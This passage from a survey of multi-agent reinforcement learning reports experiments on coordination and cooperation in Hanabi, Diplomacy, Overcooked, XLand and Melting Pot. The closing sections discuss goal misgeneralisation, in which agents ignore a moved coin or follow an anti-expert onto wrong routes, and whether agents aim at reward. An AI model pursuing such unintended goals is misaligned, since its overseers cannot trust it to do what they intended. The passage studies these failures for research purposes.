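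The penalty added α times the message's length to the quantity that training minimises, with α = 0.5. The agents then used shorter messages for common inputs than for rare ones, but fewer runs succeeded. In a version with 1,000 symbols, values of α above 1 prevented the agents from learning to communicate at all. Penalising length makes a code more like human language in one respect, but the choice of symbols remains as arbitrary as before.

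### Hanabi and partners from another training run

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They play cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and too many wrong plays end the game. Hints are limited, and each one points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank, so players try to convey more than a hint's literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to mean that the partner should play its leftmost card.

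In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. They then paired agents that had used the same method but had not trained together.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
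| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but failed almost completely when paired with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner treated the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Both agents were rewarded for points and skilled at getting them, so neither incentive nor capability in the usual sense explains the failure.

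Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game about levers. Two players each pull one of ten levers, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair trained together through self-play learns to pull the same one of the nine and earns 1. Agents from different pairs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because no other lever has the same payoff.

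Other-play trains agents to find choices like this. If J is the expected return and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, the method looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy and the average runs over all the relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that pulls one of them meets its relabelled partner one time in nine, while the tenth lever is unaffected and earns 0.9.

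The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, and other-play shuffles them randomly for each agent during training, so a convention that depends on blue in particular stops working. Ranks aren't interchangeable because a 1 has to be played before a 2. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents usually hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. Agents learned to use colours instead only when they received a temporary bonus of 0.25 for each colour hint.

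Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices that the designers have listed. The worst partner among Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are shuffled. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable helped with this, probably because it tied their decisions to what the hints literally revealed. Used without other-play, this training improved agents' scores with partners they hadn't trained with more than other-play alone did.

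Network size also affected cooperation between agents from different training runs. Among agents trained with other-play alone, the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, and scores fell as the networks became more complicated, even though the reward stayed the same. A larger network can represent more conventions, so two training runs have more ways to end up with different ones.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the agent trained by other-play and card prediction, and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, so an agent can play well with partners from other training runs and still play much worse with people. Because the two agents also had different training set-ups, this is a weaker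 test of other-play than the comparison among agents.

### Diplomacy and incompatible alliances

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that players need alliances because nobody can win without help. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order names the exact move the other player makes. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, so allies have to anticipate each other's orders.

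In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, starting from random networks. A turn can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many to compare, so one network proposes promising orders for every player. An algorithm then searches for an approximate equilibrium among these orders, trying small changes to them during the search. Training adjusts the network to propose the equilibrium orders more often, while a second network learns to predict how good a position is.

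DORA beat leading human players in a two-player version of the game, where alliances are impossible. It scored 78 per cent over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. An agent as good as the rest would score one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. DipNet is a network that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games.

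| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Self-play agent started from human data | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA did better than average among DipNets and only a little worse than average among SearchBots, so its reputation for failing among human-like agents needs some qualification. Still, these results fall far short of its dominance when six copies play together. SearchBot, which did far better than DORA among DipNets, could do almost nothing in a group of DORAs.

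In a comparison between two DORA runs with different random seeds, an agent from the first run scored 7.5 per cent among six from the second, and an agent from the second scored 3.2 per cent among six from the first. A difference in strength can't explain both low scores. The two runs had evidently learned incompatible ways of coordinating, such as which region to attack together and whose unit should lead. This makes it unlikely that DORA was simply a stronger player than SearchBot and that the SearchBots were lucky or allied against it.

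*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a later tournament of 200 games, each with one artificial agent and six humans. DORA, one of the agents, averaged a score of 13 per cent, close to an equal share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The paper's new agent, Diplodocus-High, averaged 27 per cent and ranked first, though the margins of error were too wide to establish that it was better than the best humans.

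Diplodocus learned by self-play too, but with a penalty for departing from human habits. Its training used the utility

u − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected reward, π is the agent's policy, τ is a policy that imitates human games, and D is the same measure of difference between probabilities that Jaques and colleagues used for influence. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to human play.

Starting self-play from human data was not enough without this continuing penalty. In games among artificial agents, an agent that started from human data and then trained without the penalty scored 15 per cent, hardly more than DORA's 13 and well below Diplodocus-High's 28. Its moves also became less like human moves as training went on. Another agent, which had no penalty on its own moves but trained against players that closely imitated people, averaged 23 per cent in the human tournament. Much of the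 improvement over DORA may therefore come from training with human-like players rather than from playing like a human.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even unlimited computing power and memory would not guarantee that self-play produces an agent compatible with people when cooperation matters. Extra capability helps an agent carry out a convention, but gives it no information about which one strangers will use.

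### Training a partner for people without human data

Overcooked gives more encouraging results. Two cooks share a small kitchen, and both get the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a network that imitated people. It proposed training agents with a model of human players.

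Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the training partners instead. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, and save each one at the start of training, halfway to its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to work with all of them.

The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them. But when a whole population learns together, its members tend to settle on the same habits. This may be why Hu and colleagues got poor results from population training in Hanabi.

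The table gives the average number of soups delivered with partners that the new agent had not trained with.

| Partners used in training | With an imitation of a person | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final versions with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Final and earlier versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final and earlier versions with varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

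Training with 32 separately trained experts did not make the agent a good partner. Adding less skilled versions of those experts more than doubled its score when it played with a model imitating a person. The agent may therefore have learned mainly to cope with partners that are slow or stand in the way, and only secondarily to recognise different conventions.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to all the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play. It also divided its work between two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents stuck to one pot.

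This is good evidence that training without human data can produce a partner that suits people, but weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary. The researchers selected agents for the human study partly by testing them with the imitation of a person, so human data guided the selection, though not the training. The rival human model had also learned from half of only 25 recorded games.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) suggests that people differ in their conventions and that training an agent for several of them helps. It trained an agent on deliberately different ways of playing Overcooked. This was the only agent in the study whose human partners outscored people paired with an expert human.

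### When training without people is enough

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with varied partners, which is most useful when people reveal their convention during play. It works in Overcooked partly because a cook can watch its partner and adjust. It would fail in the one-shot lever game. The trained partners would be spread over the nine levers that pay 1, so the best reply would be to pull one of those nine, which would usually not match the partner's choice. Other-play finds the better answer there, but only because someone has specified which levers are interchangeable. Using symmetry in this way is most useful when people can't reveal their convention during play.

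Both methods also assume that the reward describes what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so all the partners in the fictitious co-play pool learn to make it. If an agent trained with these partners works with a person who dislikes onions and collects tomatoes, the agent spoils the tomato soup. Training more partners from different random seeds wouldn't help, because they would all train for the same reward.

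When many conventions are equally good and a stranger has no time to work out which one is in use, information about the convention has to come from people. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of language. Agents that develop their own way of talking in a cooperative game would almost certainly not arrive at English, even if their messages became short and compositional.

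## XLand and Melting Pot: generally capable agents in cooperative and competitive games

Most of the agents described so far learned one game with one kind of reward, so it is hard to tell how much their skill depended on that reward. Even the hide-and-seek agents, whose game produced an unusually wide range of behaviour, could do little with their skills outside it. At DeepMind, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained a single network on about 700,000 games and gave it a goal as part of its input (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). They also tested whether the agent cooperated more as it and its partners became more capable.

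### The goal as an input

The games take place in XLand, a collection of computer-generated 3D worlds with ramps, floors at different heights and movable objects such as cubes and spheres. Up to three players see the world in first person and can carry objects. Each also has one of two gadgets. The first freezes an object for five seconds. The second "tags" an object or another player, removing it for three seconds before returning it to where it started.

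A goal is built from simple statements about whether one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. The 212 available statements can be negated, joined with "and" to make an option, and several options can be joined with "or". With each statement counting as 1 if true and 0 if false, a player's reward at each step is

r = max over options ( min over the statements in the option )

The reward at each step is therefore 1 if at least one option is satisfied and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps, so no player can earn more than 900. The network receives its own goal in coded form rather than as a sentence. It does not receive the other players' goals, and it must infer from its observations whether it is being rewarded.

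To measure a game's competitiveness, Stooke and colleagues list every combination of true and false statements that could occur. Among the combinations that reward at least one player, competitiveness is the fraction that don't reward everyone. Three games in a world with a yellow pyramid and a yellow sphere illustrate the measure.

| First player's goal | Second player's goal | Competitiveness |
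|---|---|---|
| Pyramid is near sphere | Pyramid is near sphere | 0 |
| Pyramid is near sphere | Pyramid is not near sphere | 1 |
| First player holds sphere | Second player is near pyramid | 2/3 |

In the top game, the only rewarding state rewards both players. In the middle game, every state rewards exactly one. The bottom game has two independent statements, which give four combinations. Three of these reward someone, and two of those three reward only one player, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3 even though both players can be rewarded at once. High competitiveness therefore doesn't always mean that the players have a reason to interfere with each other.

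Whether a goal is cooperative or competitive depends on the goals of the other players. In the top two games, the first player receives the same input, which tells it to bring the pyramid and the sphere together. It can tell whether the second player is helping only from that player's behaviour. The second player's goal differs between the two games by a single "not". In both games it has to find the sphere, pick it up and carry it somewhere, so it needs the same skills to help the first player as to thwart it.

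Stooke and colleagues observed that the agent tags a player who is holding an object relevant to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends to do with it. This is a sensible defence in the middle game, but in the top game it could send away a partner who was bringing the sphere to the pyramid.

### Choosing tasks and training in generations

A task combines a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. An untrained agent would earn nothing in most tasks and learn nothing from them, while a skilled agent would learn little from easy ones. Before using a task, the training program therefore compares the agent with a player that acts at random, running each for ten episodes. It keeps the task only if:

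1. the agent seldom gets a high score, so the task isn't too easy;
2. the agent usually does better than the random player, so the task isn't too hard;
3. the random player does badly, so the reward requires some skill.

For example, the filter might reject a task if, in any of the ten episodes, the agent scored above 450 or failed to beat the random player by at least 2. The thresholds change during training. Several agents train in parallel with different thresholds, and the program replaces an agent with a modified copy of another that does better across the range of tasks.

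Training ran for five generations. At the start, agents had only two co-players, one that did nothing and one that acted at random. The best agent of each generation then joined the co-players for the next, and new agents learned partly by matching its choices of action for their first 4 billion steps. In the first two generations, agents were rewarded for satisfying a goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again, which encouraged them to explore. Later generations learned from the ordinary reward.

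From the third generation on, the filter selected stronger co-players and more competitive games, although nobody had set it to do so. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter in a separate test, the agents' score on their weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

The final test used 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks. It covered two- and three-player games, with equal numbers from each band of competitiveness and of balance, which measures how evenly matched the players' goals are. None of these worlds or games had appeared in training.

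| Measure on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one rewarded step | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Score on the median task | 79% | 112% |

The scores are percentages of what the best mixture of previously trained agents achieved, so they can exceed 100. Nearly all the tasks in which the final agent earned no reward required it to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. People couldn't do these tasks either, because success depended on the other player's cooperation.

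One failure was due to the agent itself, which had broad skill with objects and routes but much less skill at influencing what another player did. In one hand-designed task, the co-player always followed the agent, so the agent could have led it to the target floor. The agent didn't discover this, but it learned to do it reliably after 100 million more steps of training on the task, which took about half an hour.

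### Changing the goal halfway through

If the agent's skill is largely separate from its goal, it should still perform well when the goal changes. Stooke and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks with one-statement goals, giving the agent one goal for 450 steps and then another for 900. It did almost as well on the second goal as an agent that started with that goal, although goals had never changed during an episode in training.

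The network's design probably helped. One part keeps a memory of what the agent has seen and done, without receiving the goal directly. A later part uses the goal to select what matters from this memory. This design partly separates knowledge from goals, and a network without that separation might switch less easily. In another test, replacing this design with a simpler network reduced performance by roughly 30 per cent.

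The co-players in the goal-switching test stood still, so the agent never had to switch from helping an active partner to opposing it. The hide-and-seek tests come closer, because the same network played both the seeker, whose goal was "see the other player", and the hider, whose goal was "don't be seen by the other player". The agent had never trained on this pairing of goals, but later versions were better at both hiding and seeking.

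### More cooperation with more capable partners

To study how behaviour changed with training, Stooke and colleagues saved a version of the fifth-generation agent every 10 billion steps, 13 in all. They paired every version with every other and with a copy of itself, and ran 1,000 episodes of each game for each of the 169 pairings. The agents had trained only with agents from earlier generations, never with these versions.

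One of the games was based on chicken. Later, more capable versions of the agent cooperated more with copies of themselves than earlier versions did. But an agent was more likely to choose the dominating behaviour when it played with a less capable version from very early in training.

Stooke and colleagues suggest this is because cooperation needs two players able to carry it out. The exact goals support this explanation. Each player had the same three options.

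| Option | Who must see the yellow pyramid | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | The other player | Yellow cube and sphere are in sight of each other, and black and purple pyramids are not |
| Dominate, first way | The player, but not the other player | Black cube and sphere are in sight of each other |
| Dominate, second way | The player, but not the other player | Purple cube and sphere are in sight of each other |

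A player can't be rewarded for cooperating unless the other player sees the yellow pyramid. If a poorly trained partner never finds it, cooperating is impossible and one condition for dominating is already met. A partner that does find it makes cooperating possible and dominating harder. Two cooperating players also need only one arrangement of objects, since the same yellow cube and sphere count for both players.

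The agent's incentive, as the term is used here, includes its partner's competence, because that competence affects which behaviour earns reward. Even with the same reward formula, an agent that is good at maximising reward should behave differently with a competent partner.

The game is also a weaker social dilemma than its name suggests. Stooke and colleagues give the payoffs as R = 1, P = 0, S = 1 and T = 2. R is not greater than S, and 2R is less than T + S, so the game fails two of the conditions for a social dilemma. The payoffs also count how many options a player could satisfy, not how much reward it would get. A player that satisfies both dominating options still gets 1 per step, the same as a player that satisfies the cooperative one. The extra option makes dominating easier but no more rewarding, so cooperation in this game doesn't require an agent to give up reward for its partner.

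The other game tested whether agents avoid conflict. The first player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the second wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away. With more training, the first player more often chose the purple sphere, which the other player didn't need. This didn't raise its average reward when it played with copies of itself. Early versions, which didn't avoid conflict, earned less reward as their opponents became better trained.

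An agent that cares only about its own reward has good reason to leave a skilled rival's sphere alone. But the experiment used only one world with fixed colours, so the agent might also have developed a preference for purple spheres or for that side of the room. Running the same world with a motionless second player, and then swapping the colours, would help rule this out.

All 13 versions received the same goal and were scored by the same formula, so a change in assigned goals doesn't explain why some cooperated more. The network might still have learned some general tendency to help others, but the hide-and-seek results count against a broad one, because the versions that cooperated more in the chicken game were also better at frustrating each other when their goals were opposed. The simpler explanation is that training enabled the agents to reach more outcomes, including some that needed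 two competent players.

A stronger test would separate a partner's general ability from the outcomes it makes available to the agent. An experimenter could pair a late version of the agent with a simple program that walks to the yellow pyramid and looks at it. If the agent cooperated with this program as readily as with a copy of itself, its cooperation would depend on the available outcome rather than the partner's general ability. Another test could make the agent choose between its own reward and a larger reward for its partner, so that cooperating meant giving up reward. Neither the chicken game nor the conflict game included such a choice.

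### Melting Pot: playing with strangers

The 13 versions in XLand all came from one line of training. Melting Pot tests agents with players whose behavior may never have appeared in the agents' own training group. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 test scenarios built from 21 games, including versions of Cleanup, Harvest and the stag hunt.

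Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but not with the strangers used in the test. The agents' networks do not learn during the test. In some scenarios a few strangers join a majority of tested agents, and in others the tested agents join a majority of strangers. A third kind of scenario fills every position with copies of one tested agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

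Leibo and colleagues trained most of the strangers by reinforcement learning too. They gave the strangers special rewards, for instance for cleaning, and sometimes combined several learned behaviours with simple rules. In the seven-player version of Cleanup, the best behaviour can depend heavily on the strangers.

| Tested agents | Strangers | What serves the tested agents best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 that clean and rarely eat | Eat and leave the cleaning to them |
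| 4 | 3 that eat and never clean | Keep the river clean without their help |
| 3 | 4 that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps | Clean while they eat, and eat while they clean |
| 5 | 2 that clean only if at least two others do | Send two cleaners first, then withdraw one |

An agent can therefore score well in Melting Pot without cooperating. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, a single tested agent joins seven players that nearly always cooperate, and it scores highest by exploiting them.

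### Selfish and prosocial agents compared

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial version. Selfish agents learned to maximise their own reward, while prosocial agents learned to maximise the group's average reward. They trained no prosocial versions for zero-sum games, where that average is always zero. The networks were similar in size and each agent trained for a billion steps, so the main difference between the two versions was the reward.

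Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In the stag hunt and in a game about choosing between two composers, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms did about as well as selfish agents when each group played among its own kind. When they played with strangers, the prosocial agents' scores dropped closer to those of a random player. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so players that defected could exploit them.

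The payoffs suggest that this happens for different reasons in different games. Suppose an agent meets a partner that doesn't cooperate. The table gives the rewards from one encounter in two of the Melting Pot games.

| Game | Agent cooperates: own reward | Agent cooperates: joint reward | Agent defects: own reward | Agent defects: joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
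| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, even a fully prosocial agent should hunt hare with a partner that hunts hare, because this gives the pair 4 instead of 2. An agent that keeps hunting stag fails to maximise its own prosocial reward, probably because it trained only with agents that hunted stag and so never learned when to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperating with a defector does maximise the joint reward, so a defector can exploit a prosocial agent even if the agent understands its partner perfectly. More varied training partners could correct the mistake in the stag hunt, but they would not remove the incentive to keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

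Sharing rewards also made it harder for agents to learn which actions helped, as full team spirit did in Dota 2. As a result, some prosocial agents did little, especially in games where agents run chemical reactions together.

In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues also trained "exploiters", selfish agents that practised directly on the test scenarios, to estimate the highest possible score. In Cleanup and the open version of Harvest, other agents sometimes beat the exploiters. Practising with the same players used in the test didn't make up for a reward that discouraged cleaning or restraint.

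The main score also leaves out much of what prosocial agents do for others, because it averages only the tested agents' rewards. As an invented example, suppose three selfish agents earn 10 each in a game of Cleanup, while four strangers earn 2 each. If three prosocial agents replace the selfish ones, they earn 7 each and the strangers earn 6 each. The selfish agents score higher, but the total reward is 38 with them and 45 with the prosocial agents.

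Leibo and colleagues measured the strangers' rewards separately, in scenarios where the tested agents did not outnumber them. On average the strangers earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to play well. In chicken, the strangers gained a great deal, but their rewards were slightly less equal, probably because not all of them found a prosocial agent to exploit.

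Leibo and colleagues trained each kind of agent only once per game, so some differences between agents in a particular game may be due to chance. The overall pattern is more reliable because it covers many games and three algorithms.

### Later tests and the Melting Pot contest

Researchers have since expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) evaluates "social generalization", meaning how well agents handle new social situations with both familiar and unfamiliar individuals. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) is a benchmark for open-ended learning by several agents at very large scale, and *PC3D* (2026) concerns agents that must cooperate without practice when their teammates vary. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests agents built on language models, which are influenced by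 the human text they were trained on.

A contest based on Melting Pot gives better evidence about whether high-scoring agents are also good at cooperating. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later used the results in *Beyond the high score* to estimate how good each entry was at different aspects of cooperation.

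Their method starts with a list of the social abilities each scenario requires. It assumes that an entry is more likely to do well when its abilities exceed the scenario's demands, and uses this assumption to estimate each entry's abilities from its scores. An entry that does well only in scenarios that demand little cooperation gets a low estimate for cooperation, even if its average score is high.

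Entries with greater cooperative ability sometimes scored higher, but not consistently. Some lower-scoring entries were better at particular aspects of cooperation than higher-scoring ones. The top entries were also more likely to do well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team concentrated on such scenarios, where cooperation brought little advantage.

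These estimates depend on people's judgements of what each scenario requires, and Tešić and colleagues recommend making those descriptions more precise. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used fixed rules written for particular games. An entry could therefore score well without learning to cooperate, but the winner's success is poor evidence about how capability affects cooperation in agents that do learn.

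## What the experiments separate: incentive, capability and motive

Most of the experiments changed either what the agents were rewarded for or how well they could learn. The table shows the result of each comparison and the other explanation it does not rule out.

| Case | What varied | What stayed the same | Effect on cooperation | Remaining rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Reward for scoring | Game and networks | Long rallies near the cooperative end only | Agents may have been too weak to rally at middle settings |
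| Dota 2 | Share of teammates' rewards | Game and network | Unclear, since the tests measured winning | Growing skill and identical networks |
| Gathering | Network size | Game and reward | Fell with the larger network | Two sizes can't show a trend |
| Wolfpack | Network size | Game and reward | Rose with the larger network | Larger networks may just find joint hunting sooner |
| Cleanup and Harvest | Concern for others in the reward | Game | Usually rose | Prompt penalties also make learning easier |
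| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Learning rule | Payoffs | Rose from near zero | Partners' responses changed too |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Random partners, present or absent | Payoffs and learning rule | Vanished without them | Such partners also train agents to adapt |
| Hide-and-seek | Scale of training and the world | Team reward | Teammates shared work | No run had separate rewards |
| Negotiation | Selfish or prosocial reward | Network and channels | Only prosocial agents used symbols | Conflict may make a code harder to discover |
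| Signalling | Vocabulary and memory | Reward | Codes became compositional | Both changed at once |
| Hanabi | Training method | Reward | Rose between separately trained agents | Other-play adds knowledge of the game's symmetries |
| Diplomacy | Use of human data | Game | Rose among human-like players | Training partners changed as well |
| XLand | Amount of training | Goals | Rose between capable partners | Capable partners make more outcomes possible |
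| Melting Pot | Selfish or prosocial reward | Networks and training time | Rose in Cleanup, open to exploitation elsewhere | Too little variety among training partners |

Rewarding agents for other agents' success usually increased cooperation, while changes in capability increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. But a good joint score doesn't always mean that agents help each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) studies agents designed to work with unfamiliar partners and reports that those trained on task reward alone depended on each other's actions hardly more after training than before. Adding a bonus for useful dependence increased that dependence, while task scores stayed similar.

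### Why incentive and capability are hard to separate

Experimenters usually judge an agent's capability by the reward it earns, so the choice of reward determines what counts as skill. In Pong, a sharply angled shot that the other player misses is good play under the competitive reward but a mistake under the fully cooperative one. Changing the reward can change which of two agents looks more capable, even if neither has learned anything new.

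Skill also affects which behaviour earns more reward. Suppose an accurate agent in Gathering needs 10 steps to hit its rival, an inaccurate one needs 40, and the hit removes the rival for 25 steps. When apples are scarce, attacking increases an agent's reward only if the rival is gone for longer than the attack takes. The accurate agent therefore gains by attacking and the inaccurate one loses, although they have the same reward function and the same rules.

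*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar effect with a single agent that earns reward by chopping down trees. The more trees are left, the faster new ones grow. At first the agent chops so poorly that trees stay plentiful, and chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it chops well, it clears nearly all the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the trees alone until about seven have grown. A ruined resource therefore does not by itself show that agents had conflicting interests.

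Incentives affect skill in turn. Leibo and colleagues point out that learning to cooperate may be hard with a partner that consistently defects. A wolf whose partner always hunts alone gets no practice at joint hunting. If the reward favours hunting alone, both wolves may end up with little reason to cooperate and little skill at it.

Shah and colleagues propose a provisional definition of capability that relies less on an agent's current behaviour. A model is capable of a task if it can learn to do it well with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. By this standard, the XLand agent was probably capable of leading another player to a target even when it failed to do so, because it learned to in about half an hour. One could test the smaller Gathering networks by briefly rewarding them for hitting the rival. If they soon aimed well, inability to aim would be a poor explanation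 for their peaceful behaviour.

### A two-by-two test

A better experiment would test agents at two levels of capability under each of two payoff structures. Cooperating would earn an agent more reward under one structure, and defecting would earn it more under the other. The experimenter would measure capability on a separate task, such as hitting a moving target. The cooperation rates in the table are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts.

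| Hypothesis | Cooperation pays, low capability | Cooperation pays, high capability | Defection pays, low capability | Defection pays, high capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only incentive matters | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Capability favours cooperation | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Capability favours defection | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Capability helps agents do what pays | 60% | 90% | 40% | 10% |

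The rise from 60 to 90 per cent in the version that rewards cooperation does not show that capable agents are more cooperative in general. An experimenter might mistakenly conclude that it does without also testing the version that rewards defection.

Gathering and Wolfpack together approximate this design, with two games and two network sizes. The larger network had opposite effects in the two games. The bottom row predicts this kind of reversal, and no other row allows it.

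The comparison is only approximate because the games differ in more than their payoffs. If Leibo and colleagues' explanation of the reversal is right, capability helps agents do what is difficult rather than what earns more reward. The games also use different measures of defection, so one can compare the direction of the two changes but not their size.

Gathering's results slightly favour the explanation based on difficulty. If greater capability only helped agents find the most rewarding behaviour, the larger network should have attacked less when apples were so plentiful that attacking wasted time. But according to DeepMind's summary, it was more aggressive at every level of scarcity. This argument holds only if the networks were compared in settings with that many apples. A cleaner experiment would vary the rewards and the difficulty of each behaviour separately within one game.

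### Does an agent trained on reward aim at reward?

Even a perfect two-by-two experiment would not show what the agents were aiming at. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained to maximise reward doesn't necessarily want reward, so we can't assume that it cooperates only to get it.

During training, reward changes the network so that, in similar situations, it becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to the reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever parts of the network enable the robot to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. If the robot later finds out what the button does, its training has given it no particular tendency to press the button.

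Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Training usually doesn't test this preference, because agents get the reward by completing the task. If the task is binning rubbish, selecting agents that earn a lot of reward also selects agents that bin a lot of rubbish. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about other things.

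Theorems prove that some learning algorithms end with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could manage. The stag-hunt agents that kept settling for plants are a small example of learning that did not reach the highest-reward policy.

Others think Turner overstates the case. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The argument is most convincing for agents that plan, because they predict the reward from several courses of action and pick the one with the highest. The agents that simulated 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma before each move come close to planning this way.

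A network might also learn to plan for reward without anyone designing it to. Turner restricts the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, and accepts that very varied training might make an agent focus more on reward itself. If an agent has to do something different in every game, earning reward may be the only thing its tasks have in common. XLand's 700,000 games are closer to such varied training than the other experiments, although its agent also received a description of its goal.

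The Q-learners in Pong and Gathering fall in between. Their estimates of return come from past training, so if the network stopped learning and apples then stopped giving reward, the agents would keep collecting them. For such simple agents, "aiming at reward" may only mean acting on what used to earn it.

### Following a partner that leads the wrong way

An agent can therefore learn something other than what its designers intended, even when they reward exactly the right thing. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in a new situation, but its behaviour fits an unintended goal that had worked equally well in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a well-known example. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent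 ignored it and went to the end of the level.

In Shah and colleagues' main example, an agent in a 3D world with obstacles has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot sometimes shows it the right order, then disappears partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. Following the bot itself earned no reward, although part of the training taught the network to predict the bot's position.

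The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did much worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it could have detected the problem. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that it even repeated a wrong route after the demonstrator had gone. The researchers found this unsurprising, since the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts.

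Shah and colleagues contrast this with a simpler failure, in which they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the edge of the map. That result showed a loss of ability but gave no evidence about the agent's goal. With the anti-expert, the agent still found its way around obstacles and kept up with its partner, so "follow the partner" described its behaviour better than "visit the spheres in the right order".

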